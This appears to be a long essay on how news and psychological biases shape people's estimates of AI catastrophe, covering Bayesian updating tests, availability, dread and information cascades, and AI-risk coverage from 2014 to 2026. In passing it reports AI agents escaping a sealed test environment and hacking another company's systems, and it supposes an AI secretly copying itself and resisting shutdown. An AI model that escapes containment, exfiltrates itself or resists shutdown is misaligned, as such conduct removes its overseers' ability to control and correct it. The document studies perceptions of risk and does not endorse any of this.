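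For example, the probability that two tosses of a fair coin both land heads starts at 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to zero and movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so movement is 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses removed.

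If an estimate moves from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is (2p − 1)(p − q). This averages zero because the average value of q is p.

A forecaster might go from 5% to 15% after a news event and back to 5% when the story fades. Each change is 0.10, so movement is 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02. Uncertainty is 0.0475 at both the start and the end, so the reduction is 0, meaning the forecaster learned nothing on balance.

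A careful forecaster could easily produce the same series, because the equality holds only on average. Suppose a forecaster at 5% is waiting for a laboratory to publish safety results. There is a 20% chance of bad results, which would justify raising the estimate to 15%, and an 80% chance of good results, which would justify lowering it to 2.5%. The weighted average of the two is 5%, the starting estimate. If the results are bad, outside auditors will check them, and are equally likely to confirm the problem, which would justify 25%, or trace it to a faulty test, which would justify 5%. A forecaster who updates correctly at every step therefore has a 10% chance of going from 5% to 15% and back.

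A single series of forecasts can be strong evidence of incorrect updating if it contains enough movement, measured as the sum of squared changes. A correct updater who starts at 5% has at most a 5% chance of accumulating movement of 0.95 or more. A forecaster would need 48 round trips between 5% and 15% to reach that total. Too little movement in a single series never proves incorrect updating, because a correct updater may have seen a long run of unremarkable days.

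For this reason the test works best on many series together. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when total movement is at least 3, which would take 150 series like the one above. They applied it to 593,218 estimates that 3,408 volunteer forecasters gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. Forecasters who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. Random errors in reporting also add movement, but they would have had to be implausibly large to explain the result.

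The two other sources they examined came closer to the ideal. A website's algorithmic predictions for baseball games moved 7% too little. Prices on Betfair, a British betting exchange, moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% once the researchers removed very small trades. The volunteers were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, which may be one reason they did worse than people betting their own money.

The test detects a fault that calibration can miss. If a forecaster reacts sensibly to the latest report but forgets everything before it, the events they put at 20% may well happen 20% of the time. The forecaster would then look perfectly calibrated, even though their estimates keep swinging and never settle. Someone whose p(doom) depends on this week's news could behave the same way.

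The test is difficult to apply to AI catastrophe for a different reason. It has the advantage of not requiring the question to be resolved, but it does require many independent series of estimates, and a thousand forecasters answering one question about extinction all respond to the same events. If evidence of danger accumulates, their estimates will rise together and show excess movement even if each forecaster has updated correctly. A rise from 5% to 10% that never reverses counts as an excess of 0.045, more than twice that of the round trip, because uncertainty has increased. The test could be more informative if forecasters also answered many shorter-term AI questions. Surveys that draw a new sample each time cannot be used for the test, since they do not follow anyone's estimate over time.

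Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler used the same approach on sports betting and stock options, and found too much movement when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. They think the strength of the evidence explains this pattern. In their experiment, 500 people saw signals of 16 different strengths. People overreacted to signals with a likelihood ratio below roughly 1.8, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to stronger ones. Most daily news about an event that may be decades away is weak evidence, so people probably overreact to it.

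### Hard cases

When an employee resigns from an AI company to warn about its dangers, the resignation is evidence, because the employee has seen things the public has not and is giving up a salary to speak about them. The strength of that evidence depends on how often employees would resign with such warnings if the danger were small, and large companies will always have a few worried people. If such a warning is 1.5 times as likely when the danger is real, a reader who put the probability of catastrophe at 5% should raise it to 7.3%. Support from colleagues adds some evidence, because it makes it less likely that the employee has misdescribed the company, but colleagues have mostly seen the same things, so they are not independent witnesses.

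A warning does not become more credible because more people see it. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his warning drew more than 100 million views, but Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that this reach did not make the claim more credible than earlier warnings. Average estimates can still rise with the volume of coverage without anyone overreacting. If the warning justifies a rise of two percentage points for each new reader, the national average should rise by 0.2 points if a tenth of the country reads it and by a full point if half does. To show a distortion, a researcher would have to compare people who received the same information a different number of times.

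The same news can justify a large change in one expert's estimate and almost none in another's, depending on how likely each thought the event was. Lichtenberg also mentions reports that two OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test environment in 2026. Suppose an expert had put the chance of such an incident at 90% and the chance of catastrophe at 5%. Even if every path to catastrophe included an escape of this kind, the news would justify raising the expert's estimate only to 5/90, or 5.6%. An expert who had also put catastrophe at 5%, but the incident at 20%, could justifiably go as high as 25%.

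The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a related point in 2023 about people who became much more worried each time a better model came out. Their reaction makes sense if the progress surprised them or they got other unexpected evidence, such as experts quitting their jobs, but less sense if they expected the progress. An expert who sharply raises an estimate after an incident they predicted is either making a mistake now or had the wrong estimate before. If the predicted incident doesn't happen, the estimate should fall, even though newspapers wouldn't report the non-event. Writing down in advance how one would respond to an event makes such mistakes easier to spot.

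When a famous person repeats a known opinion, how much it should change someone's estimate depends largely on whether they had heard it before. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped to create modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about its risks, and has put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Someone who learns this for the first time may reasonably move towards that range. Someone who has known it for years learns from the next interview only that Hinton has not changed his mind, which is slightly informative if a lot has happened in between. A survey that finds higher estimates after such an interview cannot show whether the interview informed people or distorted their judgement unless it also asks what they had heard before.

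**Too little movement after strong evidence.** A definition of distortion that covers only changes would miss people who should have changed their minds and did not. It is better to measure distortion as the change that happened minus the change the news justified, which is negative when people move too little. Suppose investigators establish that an AI system has secretly copied itself to outside computers and resisted attempts to shut it down, and that this is 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. An estimate of 5% should then rise to 51%. If the pattern that Augenblick and colleagues found extends to evidence this strong, people would treat it as only seven or eight times as likely, and their estimate would rise to only about 28%. Commentators might well call this more than fivefold rise in a few days panic, even though the new estimate would be 23 points too low.

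## Ease of imagining, vividness and dread

Two reports can justify the same change in an estimate and still affect readers very differently. A table of failed safety tests may contain more evidence than an engineer's account of a model escaping, but readers will probably remember the account better. Psychologists have proposed several ways such differences could alter probability estimates. They tested most of these on everyday matters, such as deaths from stroke, and the evidence for some of the famous results has since weakened.

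### Recalling examples

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, which is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but they looked for cases where it fails. They played people recorded lists of 39 names, such as one with 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of the 99 people who judged whether a list held more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

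Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is less secure. They asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people chose first, though all five letters are more common in third place. Tversky and Kahneman argued that words beginning with K, for example, are easier to recall. But only eight consonants are more common in third place, and the test used five of them. Someone who assumed that consonants usually come first would therefore have been wrong about every letter in the test, even though the assumption holds for most consonants. When Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested a wider range of letters in 1998, people's judgements followed the real frequencies fairly well and fitted the availability explanation badly.

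Causes of death are closer to the subject of AI catastrophe. For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of a civic organisation in Oregon which of two causes killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students chose stroke. The researchers told other students that road accidents killed about 50,000 people a year and asked them to estimate the number of deaths from each other cause. They also counted the deaths that the local newspaper reported on 184 days of 1975.

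| Cause of death | Actual US deaths a year | Students' average estimate | Deaths in the local newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 36 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 278 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 | 29 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 0 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 12 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 49 |

The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also gave some causes much higher numbers than others of similar frequency. Their estimate for homicide was four times their estimate for diabetes, which killed twice as many people. Causes with more newspaper coverage tended to get estimates that were high for their true frequency (a correlation of nearly 0.6). In a later experiment, the researchers warned people not to let publicity or memorable cases bias their answers, but the answers did not improve.

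Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic followed this up in 1979 by counting coverage in two newspapers. In a passage that appears in Seenthis' *Charting Death*, they reported about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together, although disease was killing about 90 times as many people. Newspapers still favour unusual deaths. According to the chart site Voronoi, Our World in Data compared 2023 deaths with news coverage and found that homicide's share of *New York Times* coverage was 43 times its share of deaths.

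It is less clear that readers overestimate dramatic deaths as a result. Homicide had the most reported deaths of any cause in the table, yet students underestimated it by more than half. In *The perception of dramatic risks* (2024), Pachur re-examined the claim that people overestimate dramatic causes in particular, and concluded that the media are biased but people's minds are not.

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, had already complained that researchers used availability to explain results afterwards and seldom derived predictions from it. They tested four ways in which people might decide which of two risks is more common:

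- They recall cases among their family, friends and acquaintances.
- They go by how easily the name of the risk comes to mind. The researchers estimated this from the number of mentions in German newspapers.
- They have a roughly accurate sense of each frequency, blurred towards the average.
- They know only the typical frequency for the category, for example that diseases kill more people than natural disasters.

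The researchers compared these predictions with the choices of 110 students in Berlin, who judged causes of death, cancers or infectious diseases. Recall from one's own circle and blurred frequencies predicted the choices best overall. Newspaper mentions predicted them well for cancers but clearly worse for causes of death and infections.

This is evidence against the simple view that people get their sense of risk from the press, but it may not apply to AI catastrophe. Nobody has a relative who died in an AI takeover, and there is no past frequency for people to estimate, even roughly. Media stories and imagination may therefore matter more for AI than for stroke.

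Blurring may still affect estimates of AI catastrophe, because people who are unsure of a very small probability have much more room to err upwards than downwards. Suppose everyone in a group thinks extinction from AI is very unlikely, but half write 0.1% and the other half, who are unused to such small numbers, write 5%. The average is 2.55%, about 25 times what the first half wrote, even if media coverage influenced no one.

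### Imagining what has not happened

Tversky and Kahneman thought that availability also affects judgements of events too unusual to compare with past cases. In their account, people judge such an event by trying to construct a story that leads to it from the present. The event seems probable if a story is compelling and nearly impossible if no reasonable story comes to mind. They suggested, without data, that many people must have thought an accidental nuclear war more likely after seeing a film about one.

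Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the outcome it had imagined as more likely than the other group did, although neither had learned anything new about the candidates.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely, if the outcome is hard to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, and others were given symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Students who imagined catching the disease with the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to get it than students who had only read about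 it, while those who struggled to imagine the hard symptoms thought they were less likely to get it. They apparently took the difficulty of imagining the disease as a sign that they would not catch it.

If the same applies to AI, the effect of a story depends on how easily people can picture it. Films have made it easy to imagine robots hunting people. It is much harder to imagine a gradual loss of control, in which thousands of companies and ministries delegate decisions to software until nobody can take them back. A journalist who asks readers to imagine this gradual loss could lower their estimates, even if it is the more realistic danger. Tversky and Kahneman also suspected that one compelling story makes it harder to think of others. A person whose idea of AI catastrophe comes from a film may dismiss the possibility because the film was silly.

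These changes may be justified. Imagining an event adds no outside information, but constructing a story may lead people to reasons they had overlooked. Ariel Levi and John Pryor separated the effect of imagining reasons from that of picturing the outcome in a study of the first presidential debate of 1984. Imagining reasons why a candidate would win raised people's estimates, while picturing the win alone did little. So someone who raises an estimate after working out how an AI might escape human control may be learning something. This is less likely for someone who raises it after watching a film with no new argument.

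### Stories with more detail

Adding detail to a story often makes it more convincing, but it cannot make the story more probable, because every detail is one more thing that has to be true. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. About 85% of respondents thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This is the conjunction fallacy, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

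Critics such as Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer replied that people may reasonably understand "probable" as "plausible", or "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". They found far fewer errors when they asked how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description. This objection has less force against another of the 1983 experiments, in which Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The average was 0.14%. Other forecasters at the conference gave an average of 0.47% for a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a suspension of relations. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none could have read one as excluding the other. The invasion probably gave the second group a reason for the suspension that the first group had not thought of.

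The same could happen to readers of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional company almost month by month as its AIs take over AI research. In one of its two endings, the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. Suppose such an ending needs ten developments, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. A reader may find every step plausible and feel that the whole story is likely, but its probability would be about 11% (0.8^10).

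Taking 11% as the probability of AI catastrophe would be equally wrong, because the story is only one way a catastrophe could happen. Tversky and Kahneman pointed out in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people tend to overestimate the chance that every step in a chain will succeed and underestimate the chance that at least one of many things will go wrong. Planners are therefore too optimistic about projects with many stages, and people underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems such as nuclear reactors. If there were 20 independent routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 18%.

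Readers of a detailed scenario may therefore overestimate the probability of that scenario and underestimate the probability of all the routes to catastrophe it leaves out, two errors that partly cancel out. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to ask for both the probability of the scenario and the probability of AI catastrophe by any route. If the second estimate rises after reading, the reader might be correcting an earlier failure to think of routes. A reader who gives the scenario a higher probability than AI catastrophe by any route has certainly made an error.

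### Dread

The mechanisms so far concern how likely an event seems, whereas Slovic and his colleagues studied what makes people call something risky. They asked people to rate hazards on qualities such as how new they are, how well science understands them and whether people are exposed to them by choice. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so two scales could summarise them. The best-known account, Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), plots 81 hazards on these scales.

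Dread is high for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfairly distributed. Unknown risk is high for hazards that seem new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread mattered more for public opinion. People thought hazards with higher dread scores were riskier and wanted the government to regulate them more strictly. Experts' risk ratings followed expected deaths much more closely.

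Members of the public in these studies ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Yet when asked to estimate deaths in an average year, the public gave nuclear power the lowest figure of all 30. They were alarmed by what might happen in a very bad year and by the kind of harm it would be. Dread can therefore make people rate a risk as high without making them think the harm is frequent.

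AI catastrophe has nearly every quality that defines dread, and it is also new and poorly understood, so it would presumably sit near nuclear power on the map. The closest recent study, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), drew on Slovic's methods but did not measure dread or scientific understanding. In it, 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, rated statements about what AI will do within ten years. The ratings run from −100 to +100, and −100 for likelihood means "will not happen". The risk ratings refer to risk to the respondent personally.

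| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Risk: public | Risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | 42 | 31 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 | −24 | 57 | 44 |
| supervises our private life | 56 | 61 | 67 | 65 |

The experts thought the destruction of humanity much more unlikely than the public did. Dread or vivid stories could explain the difference, but so could the blurring that Hertwig and colleagues described, since the public's likelihood ratings across all 71 statements covered a much narrower range than the experts'. Each person rated 15 statements, so only about 25 experts rated each one.

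The risk ratings are hard to explain as measures of dread, because both groups rated AI that watches over people's private lives as a greater risk to themselves than AI that destroys humanity. Presumably many respondents took likelihood into account, and surveillance seemed much more likely to them. Among the public in this survey, people's average ratings of risk and likelihood were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.21), and their likelihood ratings were almost unrelated to how good or bad they thought the outcomes would be.

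Some researchers hope that knowledge will reduce fear of AI. In *Are the robots taking over?* (2024), Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain argued that lack of education about AI is one of the greatest drivers of concern about existential risk, and that coverage exaggerates what AI can do. They contrasted public fear with forecasts of AI-caused extinction that were low at the time, 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events). The evidence is mixed. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which people who were more familiar with AI built for specific tasks, and trusted it more, saw less risk in it. They also cite a study in which people who were better educated and knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as more risky. Familiarity with a current tool, such as a translation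 program, gives people little reason to change their minds about systems that do not exist yet.

### When the size of a probability stops mattering

Strong feelings about an outcome may make people less sensitive to its probability. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in 2001 by asking students how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median was $7 when the chance of a shock was 1% and $10 when it was 99%. The medians for avoiding a $20 loss at the same probabilities were $1 and $18. In another experiment, most students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but most preferred the kiss when each had a 1% chance.

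Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments around the world, reran the kiss experiment with thousands of participants and did not find the effect. The project did not repeat the electric shock experiment, so that result is not refuted, but the failed replication is a reason to be careful with the theory. All the choices were also hypothetical.

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, named the phenomenon "probability neglect" in 2002 and argued that it leads governments to over-regulate frightening but improbable dangers. He asked law students what they would pay to remove a small risk of cancer from drinking water. Students offered much less than ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. This is weaker evidence of neglect than it seems, because people are insensitive to differences between very small probabilities even when the subject doesn't frighten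 them.

Probability neglect is mainly a claim about feelings and decisions. Somebody could accurately report that they see a 2% chance of AI catastrophe and still worry as much as if it were 50%. Asking people for a probability makes them attend to it, so neglect should show up more in answers about worry, in voting or in support for a ban on advanced AI. If people are equally frightened at 2% and at 20%, a news report that moves someone's p(doom) from one to the other may hardly change what they do.

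### How dread spreads from person to person

Most people hear about AI catastrophe from someone repeating what they read. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, examined whether dread makes information change more as it passes from person to person. They arranged 154 people, mostly students in their early twenties, in 14 chains. Seven chains discussed nuclear energy and seven discussed food additives, which participants dreaded less.

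The first person in each chain read four articles totaling about 1,500 words, with 21 positive and 21 negative statements, and wrote a message for the next person. The second person read only that message and wrote another, and so on for eight positions. At the sixth position each chain split into two branches, and in one of them the sixth person also read the original articles. This tested whether balanced information could undo any drift.

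Messages became more negative along the chains. Over all positions, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. Rereading the original articles did not reverse the drift in the nuclear chains. People who reread them distorted fewer of the statements they passed on (20%, compared with 61% in the other branch), but their messages were about as negative overall, and the share of negative statements stayed well above that of the first messages.

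The evidence that dread speeds up the drift is weaker. Messages became significantly more negative along the nuclear energy chains and not along the food additive chains, but the difference between the two trends was not significant. Perceived risk rose by about 13 points out of 100 for both topics, with no detectable difference. Many of the statistical tests also treat the messages as independent, although each one depended on the message before it, so each topic had only seven independent chains. Nuclear energy also differs from food additives in many ways besides dread.

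In the experiment, people who received more negative messages wrote more negative messages and became more worried, while those who knew more about the topic were less affected. If the same happens with AI, a warning could grow starker as people repeat it, even if every outlet that first reported it was careful. Participants rated only how risky the topic seemed, so the experiment does not show whether this would change anyone's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

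### Why people may underestimate a first catastrophe

If people judge likelihood by recalling examples, they may also underestimate the probability of events that have never happened. Tversky and Kahneman quoted the geographer Robert Kates, who had studied people living on flood plains and found that they were "very much prisoners of their experience". They treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst they needed to worry about.

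Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about AI, discussed global catastrophes in a 2008 chapter on cognitive biases. He argued that small disasters ought to make people consider larger ones, but seem to set an upper limit on what people expect, and that nobody remembers a human extinction. He also thought that people reason differently about extinction, so that those who would be horrified by the death of one child make philosophical remarks about the end of humanity. He warned against detailed stories about the future because of the conjunction fallacy, in which added detail makes a story seem more probable when it is actually less so. He therefore thought that people could underrate the general danger and overrate particular accounts of it.

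In 2016, Jonathan Wiener, a legal scholar at Duke University, called the neglect of rare catastrophes "the tragedy of the uncommons". He attributed it to three causes. People cannot recall such events, they become numb to very large numbers of victims, and the threat of punishment does not deter them from causing a disaster that would leave nobody to sue or prosecute. AI catastrophe has all of these features, which may help to hide it as Kasperson and Kasperson described for other hazards. Only the first cause is directly about probability. Numbness, for example, could make people care too little about an extinction that they consider quite likely.

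*Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) examines what makes people protect themselves against rare but severe losses. In experiments from that research programme, people preferred to insure against likely small losses over unlikely large ones with the same expected loss. One explanation is that people treat a probability below some threshold as zero. If so, whether they ignore a risk can depend on the period they consider. A 5% chance of AI catastrophe over a century is about one in 2,000 a year if the risk is constant, and a person who thinks one year at a time may ignore it.

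So psychology offers reasons to expect both overestimation and underestimation, and which one occurs may depend partly on how people learn about the risk. In 2004 Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read the odds of a gamble with people who learned them by trying it on a computer. Those who read about a rare outcome tended to choose as if it were more likely than it was, while those who learned by trying tended to choose as if it were less likely, largely because they had seldom or never seen it. Somebody who tries a gamble 15 times has an 86% chance of never seeing an outcome that happens 1% of the time.

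People learn about AI both from reading about catastrophe and from using chatbots, whose mistakes are usually minor, such as getting a recipe wrong. A heavy user who rarely follows the news might therefore underestimate the risk, while someone who reads a lot about AI but seldom uses it might overestimate it. A run of alarming stories would have the most effect on people with little experience of their own. This is only a conjecture, because the experiments used small gambles with known odds.

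An AI catastrophe is also unusual among unprecedented disasters because popular culture has depicted it so often. Far fewer films show a supervolcano catastrophe, for example. Nuclear war may be a better comparison. It has never caused human extinction either, but people have seen photographs of Hiroshima, and in YouGov's 2025 poll far more people chose nuclear war than AI as a likely cause of extinction. Familiar images and partial precedents may both matter, but we can't tell from the poll how much each contributes.

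An experiment could test whether vividness and failures of imagination affect estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Researchers would give everyone the same facts and arguments about AI risk, then randomly assign some people to read a vivid story that adds no new facts. If their estimates were higher than everyone else's, vividness would be the cause. Another group could list as many routes to catastrophe as they can think of. If people normally underestimate the danger because they fail to imagine it, making the list should raise this group's estimates.

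A rise would not be proof, though. In the 1990s Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that describing an event as a list of specific possibilities generally makes it seem more likely, whatever the event. The researchers would therefore also need one group that lists ways AI development could go well and another that lists both good and bad outcomes. If estimates from the group listing both were higher than unaided ones, that would support Yudkowsky and Wiener. If they were lower, the usual stories about AI would probably be leading people to overestimate the danger.

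## AI risk in the news from 2014 to 2026

Twitter users began to link AI with danger on a large scale in the last quarter of 2014. Neri and Cozman analysed tweets about AI from 2007 to 2018 and found that people mostly had existential danger in mind. Experts who took a public position had spread the idea. In December 2014, for instance, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end humanity. Disasters had little influence, although automated trading had already contributed to some expensive accidents, such as the sudden fall in US share prices in May 2010.

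Social amplification theory usually starts with an event, such as a reactor accident, which experts and journalists then interpret. In the case of AI risk, the event was the experts' own statements. Their signal value is hard to judge because the only evidence to examine was the speakers' reasons and reputations. The statements still had secondary effects, including new companies, new research institutes and a White House policy initiative. But a count of Twitter messages does not show how probable users thought extinction was.

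### What the coverage contains

News organisations have given AI catastrophe much less room than Twitter did. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) examined English-language articles about AI published between January 2022 and October 2024. They started with 1.2 million web addresses, kept national news outlets with a known political leaning, and managed to download 42,853 articles from 27 countries. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o list the negative effects of AI that each article described, and it found at least one in 16,312 articles. The table shows how many of those articles mentioned each kind of risk, and an article could mention several.

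| Kind of risk | Share of articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy violations, discrimination |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | child abuse material, instructions for weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | human extinction, loss of control over AI |
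| Environmental | 1.9% | energy and water use |

The 7.2% is a share of the articles that reported some harm. Existential risk appeared in 2.8% of all the articles downloaded, so someone who read one article about AI every day would have come across it roughly ten times a year.

These figures are approximate. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 of the effects by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of them in a clearly wrong category. Nearly three quarters of the selected articles could not be downloaded, often because of paywalls, so the sample probably underrepresents subscription newspapers. The figures also count a front-page investigation the same as a short item that few people read.

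Existential risk made up the largest share of coverage in Europe and the Middle East (about 9%) and the smallest in Africa. It was also more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%).

South Korean coverage had even less to do with catastrophe. In *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, Kim and Jung (2025) collected 56,468 articles that mentioned generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The articles appeared on the country's largest news portal from January 2023 to June 2024. Kim and Jung also collected the ten best-liked reader comments under each article, 68,393 in total, and used software to group the articles' sentences and the comments by topic.

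The six largest topics in the articles were about business, including companies adopting AI, the chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and share prices. The largest topics in the comments included short selling, smartphones, game regulation and cryptocurrency losses. Kim and Jung concluded that the media amplified some risks, but that readers often had other concerns, so the effect on public discussion was limited.

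That conclusion needs some caution because the six largest news topics together covered only about 12% of the sentences, so the rest of the coverage could have been quite different. To compare the risks in articles and comments, Kim and Jung measured how closely the language of each topic matched the definitions of 22 risks. This method measures vocabulary and gives little evidence of how worried people were. None of the 22 risks was extinction, so the comparison could not have detected fear of it. One commenter they quote did express that fear, saying that ChatGPT brought to mind the film *Terminator* and a world in which machines keep humans as servants.

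A topic that journalists rarely cover can be much more common in what people see, because audiences choose what to watch. Kim and Jung cite Schwarz's study of 501 of the most-viewed YouTube videos about AI, in which videos that emphasized AI's threat to society more tended to attract more views and comments.

Routine news probably crowds out coverage of AI catastrophe because job losses, deepfakes and privacy breaches produce new cases every week, with victims whom reporters can interview. Extinction provides no such cases, so coverage of it depends on somebody speaking out in an open letter, an interview or a resignation, and it comes in bursts when prominent people do so. The news therefore draws attention away from the subject on ordinary days but can draw attention to it during a burst, which may be the only time most of the public hears about the danger.

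### Availability cascades

A burst of attention can generate more attention through what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade. When people hear a claim, it comes to mind more easily and seems more plausible. They repeat it, so others hear it more often and find it more plausible too.

Kuran and Sunstein described two reasons why people go along with a spreading view. One is that if many sensible people seem worried, others take this as evidence that there may be something to worry about. The other is that people want to protect their reputations. Those who doubt a danger may keep quiet because doubt looks callous, and those who fear it may keep quiet if fear looks foolish. For years a politician who talked about extinction from AI risked ridicule, but that risk was smaller once a few senators had done it. When people are protecting their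 reputations, their public statements can change very quickly while their private opinions hardly move, so an anonymous poll may show much less change than social media does.

Since the early 1990s, economists have modelled how people copy each other's opinions. Suppose people post in turn whether they think a danger is real. Each of them starts undecided, has a private hint that is right two times in three, and can see all the earlier posts. If the first two people both post "real", the third should do the same even if their own hint points the other way, because two hints outweigh one. The same is true of everyone after that, so even the thousandth post adds no new information. If the first two disagree, their hints cancel out and the next two people start afresh.

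In this model, the crowd ends up agreeing that the danger is real in 80% of cases where it is real and 20% of cases where it isn't. A thousand unanimous posts therefore have a likelihood ratio of 4, the same as two independent hints, and should raise someone's estimate from 5% to about 17%. A reader who took them for a thousand separate judgements would become practically certain that the danger is real.

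Lichtenberg points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. In the model, a true warning has the advantage because the first hints are more likely to be right. That advantage disappears if the trigger is unrelated to the truth, as when a platform's software happens to show one post to more people than another. Real cascades presumably fall between these cases. So if alarm about AI has spread by a cascade, the amount of alarm is weak evidence of danger, but that does not mean the danger is small.

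### Three warnings with very different reach

September 2026 is the best test case so far, because a warning much like earlier ones reached a far larger audience. Lichtenberg compares three researchers who resigned from leading AI companies and explained why on X, the site formerly called Twitter:

- Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The post drew 6.1 million views.
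- Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". The post drew about 1 million views in 48 hours.
- Jacob Coxon left Anthropic around 8 September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The post passed 100 million views within days.

X counts each time it displays a post, so 100 million views means fewer than 100 million people. The figure for Sharma's post also covers only two days. Still, Coxon's post had about 16 times as many views as Leike's and 100 times as many as Sharma's, and those gaps are too large to be explained by differences in counting.

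One possible reason is that the evidence had changed. OpenAI has said that during the summer its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that at first neither company knew. In July an open letter urged the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at leading AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders. Both events happened after Sharma resigned. Such an escape is evidence about whether companies can control their systems, and anybody who had not expected it had reason to become more worried.

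The escape and the letter were both public by July, but the surge of attention came in September. If the evidence alone had caused it, the surge should have come when the evidence did. The evidence may have had a delayed effect by making people more willing to believe the next insider who spoke up. We cannot distinguish this from a cascade using view counts.

Evan Hubinger, who was more senior than Coxon, also publicly backed the warning. He leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also vouched for the account.

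Hubinger's number was in line with earlier ones. Hinton had said 10% to 20%, Elon Musk had gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Axios the year before that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Hubinger's estimate was more specific because it had a deadline and named extinction, and it came from someone whose job is to prevent that outcome. As with Hinton's interviews, people who already followed the debate had much less to learn from the estimate than the millions who had never heard that researchers make such judgements.

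The statement's value as evidence also depends on the speaker's motive, because a warning that harms the speaker's employer is stronger evidence than one that helps it. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Some people saw the post as a blunder, and others saw it as a way to advertise the power of the company's products.

Lichtenberg favours another explanation, which has little to do with extinction. Americans had turned against data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, because of electricity prices and local disruption. Three separate opinion trackers found that views shifted from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. There was no such resentment when Hinton left Google in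 2023. People who already dislike an industry may be quicker to share news that its own staff think it could kill everyone.

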